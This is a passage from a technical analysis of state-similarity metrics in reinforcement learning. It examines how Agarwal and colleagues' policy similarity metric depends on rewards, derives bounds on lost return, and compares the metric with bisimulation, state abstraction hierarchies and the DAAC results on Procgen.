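Suppose the better of two actions has a value 1 higher than the other in one state and 3 higher in another, and $\tau=1$. The agent takes the better action with probability 0.731 in the first state and 0.953 in the second. Both states have the same best action, yet the total variation distance between the two policies is 0.22.

The middle states of the two three-state environments have these gaps, since the correct action earns a reward of 1 in one and 3 in the other, and the wrong action earns nothing. The distance between them is 0 with ordinary optimal policies and 0.22 with entropy-regularised policies at a temperature of 1. The metric therefore depends on the size of rewards in the example meant to show that it ignores them. At the scale $\beta=0.01$ from the jumping task, a distance of 0.22 would also make the contrastive loss treat the two states as entirely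 different.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes this distance, but not in proportion. If both rewards are ten times larger, the agent takes the correct action almost every time in both states, and the distance falls to about 0.00005. If they are ten times smaller, the agent is close to indifferent in both, and the distance is 0.05. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as scaling up the rewards, so the distance approaches the ordinary metric as the temperature approaches zero, at least where there are no ties.

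An entropy-regularised policy also reveals far more about the reward. Cao and colleagues show that for any such policy $\bar\pi$ and any choice of a value function $v$, exactly one reward function produces both:

$$R(s,a)=\tau\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The reward still has one free number per state. In the environment with 50 states and two actions, the policy removes 50 of the reward's 100 degrees of freedom, whereas an ordinary optimal policy removes none and only imposes inequalities. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in terms of transformations, finding that potential-based shaping is the only remaining freedom when rewards depend only on the state and action.

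This matters in practice because Agarwal and colleagues trained their robot agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), an entropy-regularised algorithm. Their choice of DIST for robots largely avoids the problem because it compares mean actions. A larger reward narrows the spread of the policy without moving its mean if the value of a torque falls off symmetrically around the best one. The mean can also shift with the size of the reward if the value falls off faster on one side. Comparing the full action probabilities of a SAC-style policy in a game with discrete actions would not avoid the problem.

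### Mixing random actions into the policy

Agarwal and colleagues tested how close to optimal the policy used to compute the metric needs to be. On the wide grid of the jumping task, they computed the metric from policies that take the optimal action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other action with probability $\varepsilon$. They varied $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5, at which point the policy is uniformly random, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The agent still learned by imitating the optimal actions, so any drop in performance had to come from the embedding. Generalisation stayed near its best level up to $\varepsilon=0.4$ and got worse at 0.5.

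That looks like remarkable robustness, but a short calculation explains most of it. Where two states have the same optimal action, adding the same noise to both leaves their local distance at 0. Where the optimal actions differ, one policy has probabilities $(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ and the other $(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)$, and the total variation distance is

$$\tfrac12\big(|1-2\varepsilon|+|2\varepsilon-1|\big)=|1-2\varepsilon|.$$

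If the states still come from the same optimal trajectories, every distance is multiplied by this same factor. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the factor is 0.2, so the distance between the two starting states falls from 1.92 to 0.38. The order of the distances doesn't change, so each state keeps its closest match.

The weights in the contrastive loss hardly change either, because $\beta$ is so small. The smallest nonzero distance in the task was about 0.57, and a fifth of that, 0.11, still gives a similarity of about 0.00001. For the similarity to reach one half, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.494. At exactly 0.5 all distances are 0, as in the corridor, and the contrastive loss has no effect. This calculation suggests that very little should happen until the policy is almost completely random, which fits the reported results.

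Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that noisy policies still favour the same greedy actions, which the calculation supports. The other is their Proposition C.3, which bounds the error in the distance between two states by the current and future differences between the noisy and optimal policies, starting from each state. The bound is true but much too loose to explain the result. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the policies differ by 0.4 at each step, which adds up to about 17 over a 57-step trajectory. Counting both starting states, the bound allows an error of roughly 35 in a distance of 1.92.

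The failure at 50% is the more informative result here. With no reward at all, an entropy-regularised agent has no reason to prefer any action and chooses uniformly at random. The policy at $\varepsilon=0.5$ is therefore what such an agent would do in the jumping task if nobody had defined a reward. Using it to compute the metric makes all states identical. (With more actions the same thing happens later. If the agent spreads its errors evenly over the other actions, a game with four actions loses the last of its distances at $\varepsilon=0.75$.)

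The experiment tested only unsystematic errors, equally frequent in every state. A policy that is optimal for the wrong reward makes systematic errors. If the true rewards for apple, bell and coin are 1, 0 and 0, but the policy comes from someone who believes they are 0.5, 1 and 0, the distance between $x$ and $y$ is 1 when it should be 0, even though the policy contains no randomness. A policy based on the true rewards gives the correct distance of 0 even when 40% of its actions are random.

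### What "reward-agnostic" can fairly claim

Agarwal and colleagues are open about the role of the optimal policy. It appears in their formula, and they say that computing the metric in a new environment requires the optimal policy there. They use "reward-agnostic" to contrast their metric with ones that compare amounts of reward, and in that sense the word describes a real advantage. In the jumping task, the agent earns 1 per step and a bonus of 100 when it reaches the right-hand side of the screen. Suppose it jumps with 30 steps to go in one level and 50 in another. A π\*-bisimulation metric separates the two moments because the bonuses arrive at different times, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the earlier one alone adds about 75 to the distance. The policy similarity metric ignores the bonus and compares the optimal actions, and the agent should jump at both moments.

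Some dependence on the reward is also desirable. In the first row of the table, $x$ and $y$ should count as similar, because an agent can safely copy "left" from one to the other. In the third row they shouldn't, because copying "left" from $y$ to $x$ earns 0.5 when 1 was available. The transitions are the same in both rows, so a metric that did not depend on the reward, even indirectly, would give the same distance in both. It would either miss the useful match in the first row or wrongly treat $x$ and $y$ as similar in the third.

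The experiment with coloured squares depends on the reward in this way, since the optimal actions for red and green differ only because of how the designers set the rewards. If they had rewarded jumping over green squares too, red and green states at the same point before the jump would have been at distance 0, and the contrastive loss would have trained the network to ignore colour. Agarwal and colleagues call the resulting invariances task-dependent, which is more accurate than calling them reward-agnostic.

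The policy similarity metric relies on reward information through the optimal policy, which someone must first work out using the reward. It needs less of this information than the approaches the paper contrasts it with, but describing those approaches as ones that "rely on reward information" invites the stronger reading that the metric needs none.

Of the three senses in which a metric can be free of reward, the policy similarity metric is clearly free in its formula. It is also free given the policy when each state has one best action and the policy always takes it. If actions tie for best, this holds only once someone fixes a rule for breaking ties. It does not hold when the metric uses the full action probabilities of an entropy-regularised policy, since larger rewards can then change the distances without changing any best action. The metric is not free outright, because making the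 bell worth more than the apple moves $x$ and $y$ from distance 0 to distance 1.

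## What does a small distance guarantee about actions and about values?

An agent that knows a new state is close to a familiar one can copy the familiar state's value or its best action. The policy similarity metric comes with a guarantee for copied actions but not for copied values.

### Copying the nearest state's action

Suppose an agent has an optimal policy for one environment and enters a second one. In each state $y$ of the second, it finds the nearest state $\tilde x_y$ of the first under the policy similarity metric and does what the optimal policy does there. Call the resulting policy $\tilde\pi$. Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues limits how far it departs from the second environment's own optimal policy:

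$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(Y_t),\pi^*(Y_t)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;d^*(\tilde x_y,y).$$

Here $Y_0=y$, and $Y_1, Y_2,\dots$ are the states the copying agent itself visits. One wrong action can take it to states an optimal agent would never visit, and the bound includes its mistakes there too.

At distance 0, the copying agent never departs from the optimal policy. At $\gamma=0.9$ and a distance of 0.01, the total discounted disagreement is at most $19\times0.01=0.19$. An agent that got every action wrong would have a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches $1/(1+\gamma)$. That threshold is 0.53 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.503 at $\gamma=0.99$.

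The smallest nonzero distance in the jumping task is about 0.57, so the theorem is informative there only for exact matches. In the earlier comparison of two jumps, the start of $y$ was 0.95 away from the nearest states of $x$. The bound then allows a disagreement of 189, although the maximum possible is 100 and an agent copying from $x$ makes no mistakes.

The theorem also assumes that DIST is the total variation distance. It therefore doesn't cover the robot experiments, where Agarwal and colleagues compared mean actions. A similar result for those experiments would have to assume that similar torques have similar effects.

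### Why the bound holds

The appendix proves three lemmas. The first is that changing the distances between states by at most $\delta$ changes a Wasserstein distance by at most $\delta$. The proof that the metric is unique relies on this step. The other two lemmas support an induction on the number of steps.

Let $T_n(y)$ be the expected discounted disagreement over $n$ steps of copying, starting from $y$. For a single step this is $\mathrm{TV}(\tilde\pi(y),\pi^*(y))$, which is one of the two terms in $d^*(\tilde x_y,y)$ and so can't exceed it. For one step more,

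$$T_{n+1}(y)=\mathrm{TV}\big(\tilde\pi(y),\pi^*(y)\big)+\gamma\sum_{y'}P^{\tilde\pi}(y'\mid y)\,T_n(y').$$

The next state depends on what the copying agent does, but the metric only compares the next states of optimal agents. Lemma 2 bounds the error from replacing the copying policy $\tilde\pi$ with the optimal policy $\pi^*$ at $y$. If the two policies are close in $y$, they lead to similar distributions over next states, and $T_n$ never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the replacement changes the sum by at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde\pi(y),\pi^*(y))$.

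Lemma 3 deals with the next states of the optimal agent. By assumption, $T_n(y')$ is at most $\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the distance from $y'$ to its nearest match. That match is at least as close to $y'$ as any state the optimal transport plan pairs with it, so the average of $T_n(y')$ is at most $\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the Wasserstein term of the metric. The total variation term is multiplied by $1+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, which equals $\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$, so the two terms add up to the distance times that factor.

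Lemma 3 requires the agent to use the nearest state under the true metric at every step, not only the first. A trained network that matches screens by appearance may not do this. Agarwal and colleagues call the copying scheme impractical because it requires the new environment's optimal policy. They present the theorem as a reason to learn a mapping that generalises to new states.

### From wrong actions to lost reward

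A disagreement of 0.19 is not yet an amount of reward. The performance-difference lemma makes the conversion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) credits it to Kakade and Langford (2002), and *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) arranges it in the way we need, with the action values of one policy and the visited states of the other. For discounted rewards,

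$$V^*(y)-V^{\tilde\pi}(y)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid Y_t)-\tilde\pi(a\mid Y_t)\big)\,Q^*(Y_t,a)\Big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the cost of copying for one step and then acting optimally. These one-step costs add up to the whole loss, because the value of each later state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

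If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $Q^*$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and that is the most that one complete disagreement can cost. Together with Theorem 1 this gives

$$V^*(y)-V^{\tilde\pi}(y)\;\le\;\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;d^*(\tilde x_y,y).$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, a distance of 0.01 and $R_{\max}=1$, the agent loses at most 1.9 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same distance gives a bound of 199, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100, so this bound becomes useless much sooner than the one on disagreement. The bound is informative only if the distance is below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is 0.053 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$.

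Much of this looseness comes from the proof, and a more direct argument, which Agarwal and colleagues do not give, removes it. If a copying agent and an optimal agent both start in $y$, meet the same random outcomes, and choose the same action as often as their policies allow, they earn identical rewards until their actions first differ. If that happens at step $\tau$, the copying agent loses at most $\gamma^\tau R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

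How large is $\gamma^\tau$ on average? The probability that the agents differ immediately is the total variation term. If they don't, they move on together, and the same reasoning applies in the next state with an extra factor of $\gamma$. The average therefore grows no faster than the metric's own recursion and can't exceed $d^*(\tilde x_y,y)$. The lost return is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;d^*(\tilde x_y,y),$$

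which is 0.1 in the example instead of 1.9, and is informative for every distance below 1.

Both versions contain $R_{\max}$, so the scale of the reward matters again. In the state where the agent can go left for an apple or right for a coin, suppose a copied policy goes right by mistake 10% of the time. If the apple is worth 1 and the coin 0, these mistakes lower the average reward by 0.1, but if the apple is worth 10 and the coin −100, they lower it by 11. (The gap between the largest and smallest reward plays the role of $R_{\max}$ once rewards can be negative.) The best action and the disagreement are the same in both cases. So a distance can limit how often a copying agent goes wrong, but limiting the lost reward also requires a range for the rewards in the new environment. A range is far less information than a full reward function, and at distance 0 it is unnecessary because there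 are no mistakes.

### Equal actions, unequal values

An exact match guarantees nothing about values. The rooms of the corridor, all at distance 0 from one another, already showed this. The pair of one-state environments behind Proposition C.1 is more extreme: with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, one state is worth 100 and the other almost nothing. No constant $K$ can therefore make

$$|V^*(x)-V^*(y)|\le K\,d^*(x,y)$$

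true in general, however large it is.

The proof of bisimulation's value bound relied on the reward term. The policy similarity metric replaces that term with a difference in actions, which limits the difference in reward only if the same action earns the same reward in both states. If the reward depended only on the action, values would differ by at most $R_{\max}\,d^*(x,y)$. The corridor does not meet this condition, because "right" earns a reward of 10 in the last room and 0 in all the others.

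The rewards in the jumping task happen to hide the problem. At $\gamma=0.99$, the earlier pair of jumps, with 30 and 50 steps to go, both have a value of about 101, because the points for the extra steps almost exactly offset the longer wait for the final bonus of 100. If the designers doubled the bonus, the optimal actions would stay the same, but the values would be about 175 and 162. Success at this task is therefore not evidence that an agent could copy values between matched states.

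Unlike the policy similarity metric, the π\*-bisimulation metric bounds differences in optimal value but not in optimal actions. Consider two states that the agent never leaves, with $\gamma=0.9$. In $x$, going left gives a reward of 1 per step and going right gives 0, while in $y$ the rewards are swapped. An optimal agent receives 1 per step in either state, so the π\*-bisimulation distance is 0, and copying the value of 10 from $x$ to $y$ is correct. But an agent that copies the action from $x$ goes left in $y$ forever and receives no reward. The policy similarity distance is 10, its maximum, which would discourage an agent from copying the action, but also from copying the value, even though the two values are equal.

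### Which functions does a metric make continuous?

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, study such questions systematically by asking which functions are continuous under each metric. A function of states is continuous if its values in two states become arbitrarily close as the distance between them shrinks to 0. Lipschitz continuity is a stronger property, which requires that the values differ by at most a fixed constant times the distance.

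At one extreme, a metric puts every pair of different states at distance 1, which makes every function continuous but leaves no state with a neighbour to learn from. At the other, a metric puts all states at distance 0, which makes only constant functions continuous. The policy similarity metric puts all states in the corridor at distance 0, but $V^*$ is not constant there, so it isn't continuous under the metric in any of the four senses that Le Lan and colleagues distinguish.

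Le Lan and colleagues do not include the policy similarity metric in their classification, but by definition it makes the optimal policy continuous, since $\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*(x),\pi^*(y))$ is one term of the distance. They show that if a state space has no gaps and there are finitely many actions, a deterministic policy is continuous only if it chooses the same action everywhere. The policy similarity metric avoids this restriction by putting states with different best actions at least 1 apart, which creates gaps.

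A continuous policy doesn't guarantee a continuous value function. Le Lan and colleagues prove that a policy's value function is continuous if both the policy and its action values are, but the policy similarity metric guarantees only that the policy is continuous. They also give an example where the action values are continuous but the policy isn't. The two actions have values $s$ and $s+1$ at position $s$ on a line, and a policy that switches from the first action to the second at $s=0$ has a value that jumps from 0 to 1 there.

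Le Lan and colleagues show that $Q^*(s,a)$, for any fixed action $a$, differs between two states by no more than their bisimulation distance, which is a stronger result than the usual bound on state values. They make the corresponding claim for the on-policy metric, but it can't hold in general with Castro's definition, which only bounds the difference in the value of following the policy from the start. In the example of $x$ and $y$ above, going left and then acting optimally is worth 10 in $x$ and 9 in $y$, although the π\*-bisimulation distance is 0.

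Lax bisimulation, which ignores the names of actions, keeps $V^*$ continuous but not $Q^*$. In the corridor and its mirror image, the rooms next to the chargers are both worth 10 and are at lax distance 0, but going left is worth 8.1 in one and 10 in the other.

Le Lan and colleagues tested value copying. They generated 100 random MDPs with 200 states and 5 actions, revealed the optimal values of some of the states, and gave every other state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour. Lax bisimulation had the smallest errors, much smaller than those of ordinary bisimulation or a metric computed from $Q^*$. When they copied action values instead, lax bisimulation failed to generalise and the metric computed from $Q^*$ did best. The most useful metric therefore depends on whether the agent copies state values or action values. All six metrics in the experiment used either the rewards of every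 state, including those whose values were hidden, or action values computed from those rewards.

### Bisimulation between two environments

An agent in a new environment needs distances between states of two different MDPs. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define such a distance by taking the ordinary bisimulation recursion and using the rewards and transitions of the first MDP for one state and those of the second for the other:

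$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W(d)\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big).$$

The difference between $V_1^*(s)$ and $V_2^*(s')$ is at most $d(s,s')$, so values carry over. Actions carry over too. If an agent copies the optimal action of the nearest state, Tao and colleagues prove that its lost return is at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times the largest distance between any state of the new environment and its match. (If the copied policy is not optimal at home, they add a term for its losses there.)

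The factor of 2 comes from adding two differences in value. If the new state is at distance $d$ from the familiar state it is matched to, its best value is at most $d$ higher, and the value of the copied action is at most $d$ lower. Copying therefore loses at most $2d$ of value at each step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$.

A small bisimulation distance limits the reward lost by copying the best action from one state to another, but it doesn't guarantee that this action is optimal in the second state. Agarwal and colleagues claim in their introduction that bisimulation can't provide a bound like theirs, which is true for disagreement with the optimal policy but not for lost reward. Suppose left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0.99 in one state, the rewards are swapped in another, and the run then ends. The best actions differ, but the bisimulation distance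 is only 0.01, and copying the best action from one state to the other loses only 0.01 in reward. The policy similarity distance is 1, and it would still be 1 if the wrong action lost far more.

| Metric | Return lost by copying best actions | Error from copying a value |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ × the largest distance to a match | at most the distance |
| π\*-bisimulation | no useful bound | at most the distance |
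| Policy similarity | at most $\frac{R_{\max}(1+\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ × the distance at the start | no useful bound |

$R_{\max}$ is missing from the bisimulation rows because those distances are already in units of reward. A distance of 0.01 therefore means different things in the first and last rows, and we can't compare the bounds by comparing their factors. Bisimulation supports both kinds of copying because it compares the consequences of every action, including clearly bad ones. As a result, few states are close. The policy similarity metric compares only optimal behaviour, so many more states match. Its bound depends on the match at the start, not on the worst match anywhere in the environment.

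In their longer paper, Tao and colleagues drop the requirement that the two MDPs have the same actions, and compare each action with its closest counterpart. They tested the new bound on random pairs of MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, in 100 trials for each of three discount factors. The bound held in every trial, while a measure from earlier work sometimes fell below the true loss. Twice the largest distance, without the division by $1-\gamma$, also held in every trial, but they have no proof that it always does.

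None of this helps an agent whose new environment has no defined reward, because the formula includes $R_2$. For practical uses such as moving a policy from a simulator to the real world, Tao and colleagues propose a method that requires recorded transitions from the new environment, each with a reward. Their formula for how many samples suffice treats the rewards as known and covers only the transitions. For two 20-state environments with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, it gives a worst-case figure of about six million samples of every action in every state to estimate all distances to within 1 with 95% confidence, when the largest possible distance is only 10.

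Tao and colleagues name discounting as their main limitation, since bounds with $1-\gamma$ in the denominator become infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zurek and colleagues show that value bounds don't require discounting. Their metrics also bound differences in total undiscounted reward when that total is finite. For tasks that never end and are judged by average reward, the metrics bound differences in "bias", which measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another when both lead to the same long-run average. These distances also consist of differences in reward.

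A metric could use a network's predicted rewards in place of observed ones. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* proves a value bound for such a metric, but the proof assumes that the predicted reward for each state and action equals the true reward on average. The bound therefore does not apply where no reward has been defined.

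## What is lost when states are merged because their optimal actions match?

An agent that copies from the nearest state can still tell all its states apart. State abstraction instead replaces each group of similar states with one abstract state, which gives the agent a smaller problem to plan or learn in but prevents it from responding to differences within a group. If states are grouped because their optimal actions match, the optimal policy can still be expressed in the smaller problem, but the agent may be unable to learn it there. Under any other reward, the optimal actions within a group may no longer match.

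### From whole models to single actions

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) organises existing abstractions into one five-level scheme. The same three researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table runs from the finest level to the coarsest, and its last two columns give the outcomes of planning and Q-learning in the merged problem. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

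| States in a group share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The rewards and transitions of every action | optimal | optimal |
| The action values of every policy | optimal | optimal |
| The optimal action values | optimal | optimal |
| An optimal action and its value | optimal | optimal, though the estimates may never settle |
| An optimal action | can fail | can fail |

Walsh and colleagues give bisimulation as an example of the top row. (*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* makes a finer distinction: states that meet the top row's condition are always bisimilar, but not the other way round.)

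States at policy similarity distance 0 also form groups, which are coarser than bisimulation and finer than the bottom row. Every action has the same optimal value in two bisimilar states, so the same actions are optimal in both, and a policy that breaks ties by a fixed rule makes the same choice in both. The DIST term is therefore 0. The chosen action leads to each class of bisimilar states with the same probability from both states, so the optimal transport plan only needs to move probability mass within classes. The recursion can start with every distance at 0, and distances between bisimilar states then stay at 0 in every round. Any two states at distance 0 share an optimal action, because otherwise the DIST term would be positive.

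Equal action values don't fit into this chain. States at policy similarity distance 0 can have different action values, as the rooms of the corridor with the charger do. States with equal action values can also be a positive distance apart. Suppose going left pays nothing in $u$ and $v$, but leads from $u$ to a state where going left pays 1 and from $v$ to a state where going right pays 1. Every other choice pays nothing and ends the run. At $\gamma=0.9$, going left is worth 0.9 in both $u$ and $v$ and going right is worth 0, so their action values are equal. But the optimal actions differ one step later, so the policy similarity distance is 0.9. The bottom row of the table would allow $u$ and $v$ to merge, since left is best in both.

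Exact groups of states are rare in practice, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact grouping offers little where no two situations are exactly alike. They give guarantees for approximate groups of states with nearly equal action values or nearly equal models. No general guarantee of this kind is possible for groups that share only an optimal action, because planning and Q-learning can fail on these groups even when the optimal actions match exactly.

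### A policy that the agent can express but not learn

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with two early states and two late ones. In either early state, action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good late state, where both actions give 3. Action $b$ gives 1 and leads to a bad late state, where $a$ gives 0 and $b$ gives 1. The episode then ends. Without discounting, $a$ is the best early choice, with a total reward of 3 against 2 for $b$. In both late states, $b$ is optimal.

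Suppose the agent merges the late states. The policy "$a$ early, $b$ late" is still available and optimal. But the merged state has a single value $V$, so in the early states $a$ appears to be worth $0+V$ and $b$ appears to be worth $1+V$. Action $b$ looks better for any $V$, so the agent always chooses it early, lands in the bad late state and earns 2.

Comparing future actions as well, as the policy similarity metric does, would not prevent this. If the reward for $a$ in the good late state drops from 3 to 2, no ties remain and $b$ is the only best action in both late states. The run ends straight afterwards, so the distance between these states is 0. The early states are also at distance 0 from each other, so merging by the metric produces the same groups in which Q-learning fails.

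The difficulty comes from estimating values state by state. An algorithm that compared whole policies would find that $a$ followed by $b$ earns 3 while $b$ followed by $b$ earns 2, and Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still be effective at this level of abstraction. Imitation, which is how agents learned the jumping task, also avoids the problem because an expert supplies the actions. An agent that estimates values from a policy similarity embedding is more at risk, to the extent that training puts states with unequal values in the same place. This risk was probably minor in the robot tasks, since matching frames showed the same pose and so had the same value.

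Merging states doesn't always change which action looks best. If all the rooms of the corridor become one state, going right still looks better, because going left only delays the next move and so appears to be worth 0.9 times as much.

Walsh and colleagues show that merging states whose best actions match can discard information needed for optimal planning. They propose an algorithm that solves several sample problems, finds which state features matter at a chosen level of the hierarchy, and keeps any feature that matters in at least one sample. They illustrate it on a small grid, where each state also has a colour and a counter that the agent can change. The cost of changing the colour depends on the current colour, so an abstraction that preserves all optimal action values keeps the colour and both coordinates. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour,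 and one that preserves only the best action keeps only the horizontal coordinate. Planning with this last abstraction gives a suboptimal policy in new grids. They conclude that, in general, the smallest abstraction that still guarantees optimal planning is the one that preserves the best action and its value.

### Policy irrelevance

Jong and Stone wanted agents to discover for themselves what they can ignore. They call a set of state variables policy irrelevant at a state $s$ if one action $a$ is optimal in every state $s'$ that differs from $s$ only in those variables:

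$$Q^*(s',a)\ge Q^*(s',a')\quad\text{for all such }s'\text{ and all actions }a'.$$

With a complete model, one can solve the MDP, list the optimal actions in each of these states, and check whether the lists share an action. An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of the action values. In one run of Q-learning on the four-state example, the two actions in the good late state both had a true value of 3, but their estimates ended up at 3.00 and 2.60. Taken literally, these estimates imply that only one of the actions is optimal, when both are.

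Jong and Stone propose two tests that allow for such errors. The first repeats the learning 25 times and applies the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which checks whether one action's estimates are consistently lower than another's. The variable counts as irrelevant unless the test rejects every candidate action at the 5% level. The second uses a single set of experience to fit a probability distribution over possible transition models, then draws models from it and solves each one. Confidence in an action is the share of these models in which it is optimal. The second test needs less experience than the first but more computation.

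In the Taxi problem, a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to one of four landmarks. The Wilcoxon test correctly showed that the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is in the taxi. The policy similarity metric is stricter. It assigns a positive distance to two states with the same waiting passenger but different destinations, because their optimal routes diverge after the pickup, even though their best action now is the same.

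Jong and Stone trained a classifier on 20 trajectories to extend the findings to states the taxi had not visited. It learned the correct rule for the destination, but it also learned that a taxi carrying a passenger in the rightmost column can ignore its vertical position. The best move there is usually left, but not if the passenger is going to the landmark in the top right-hand corner. Transfer can therefore go wrong if the classifier labels a relevant variable irrelevant, and even a correct abstraction may distort the agent's value estimates, as in the four-state example.

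Their remedy is to merge states only inside an option, a small policy that the agent can start like any other action and that then runs for several steps. The option ignores the variables that the classifier labelled irrelevant, but the agent still has the full state when it decides whether to start the option. When the option stops, its learning rule adds the full-state value of the state where it stopped, so differences that the option ignores still count. If the abstraction is bad, the option earns less reward than ordinary actions and the agent learns to avoid it. The option also has a 1% chance of stopping at every step, which lets the agent escape a bad one.

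Averaged over 25 trials on ten-by-ten grids with random walls, agents with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than agents without abstraction. Jong and Stone didn't include agents that merged states directly, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage the options prevented. The remedy also depends on rewards in the new grid, because both the option and the agent that chooses it learn from them.

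### When the reward changes

So far, the same reward has been used to group the states and to define the task. States $x$ (apple on the left, bell on the right) and $y$ (apple on the left, coin on the right) are at policy similarity distance 0 when only the apple gives a reward. Suppose the agent merges them, and the rewards for apple, bell and coin then change from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.5, 1 and 0.

With separate states, the agent goes right in $x$ for the bell and left in $y$ for the apple, which earns $1+0.5=1.5$ over the two states. With a merged state it must use the same policy in both. If it goes left with probability $p$, it earns

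$$\underbrace{0.5p+(1-p)}_{x}+\underbrace{0.5p}_{y}=1,$$

whatever $p$ is. A third of the available reward is out of reach, and further training on the merged state can't recover it.

The agent may not even notice. If it visits $x$ and $y$ equally often, going left in the merged state always pays 0.5, and going right pays 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which also averages 0.5. An agent that only tracks averages would conclude that its choice makes no difference. More generally, when the apple's reward $r_A$ lies between the bell's $r_B$ and the coin's $r_C$, with the bell highest, merging costs

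$$\min(r_B-r_A,\;r_A-r_C).$$

The cost is 0.5 here, which is the most it can be with rewards between 0 and 1.

The ordinary bisimulation metric would also have merged $x$ and $y$ under the first reward, because the bell and the coin were both worth nothing, so this loss isn't unique to grouping by actions. The two metrics would have differed if the first rewards had been 10, 9 and −100. The policy similarity metric would still have merged $x$ and $y$, but bisimulation would have kept them far apart, and an agent that grouped states by bisimulation could still have told them apart when the rewards changed. Even bisimulation keeps only the distinctions that mattered to the old reward. To be safe under every possible reward, a representation would have to record which object each action leads to.

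### The case for ignoring values

However, an agent that must generalise may do better without information about values. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that estimating values takes more information than choosing actions, and that the extra information can harm generalisation.

Their example comes from Ninja, one of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Two levels open with the same arrangement of objects in front of different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to go right. A standard agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. The only reward is 10 at the goal, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the opening screens would have values of about 7.9 and 6.1. The screen contains no relevant information about the level's length, so a network can only predict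 both values by memorising an incidental pattern, such as black backgrounds going with high values. If the same network also chooses actions, its choices may come to depend on the background too.

Raileanu and Fergus therefore train one network for values and another for the policy. Earlier work had found that a separate policy network learns poorly without the steady training signal that value prediction provides, so they train theirs to predict the advantage instead. The advantage is how much better an action is than what the current policy would achieve from the same state, and it depends less than the value does on how many steps remain. They call this method DAAC. A variant, IDAAC, also trains the policy's encoder so that a second network can't predict which of two screens came first in a run.

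The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and were tested on the full range of levels. The scores are relative to PPO, a standard algorithm.

| | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG, the strongest earlier method | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on the levels it trained on and better on the full range, as one would expect if it memorised less. IDAAC's further gain of 1.4 is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 6. Raileanu and Fergus also tested variants of DAAC in four of the games. Performance on new levels fell when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, and also when it predicted advantages but value errors still adjusted the shared layers. This is fairly direct evidence that fitting values harms the policy's representation. They also found that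 PPO agents trained on more levels generalised better and predicted values less accurately, but this is weaker evidence, because training on more levels could cause both.

These results support using representations that ignore values when the aim is to act well in new levels under the same reward, as it is for policy similarity embeddings. They don't support discarding values altogether, because DAAC keeps them in a separate network. Its policy network also learns how much better one action is than another, which the policy similarity metric leaves out. Each Procgen game has a fixed reward, so the experiments couldn't show whether losing information would hurt performance under a later reward. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why advantages help, and they expect the largest gains in tasks with goal states, limited views and levels of varying length.

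### Two goals that call for the same actions

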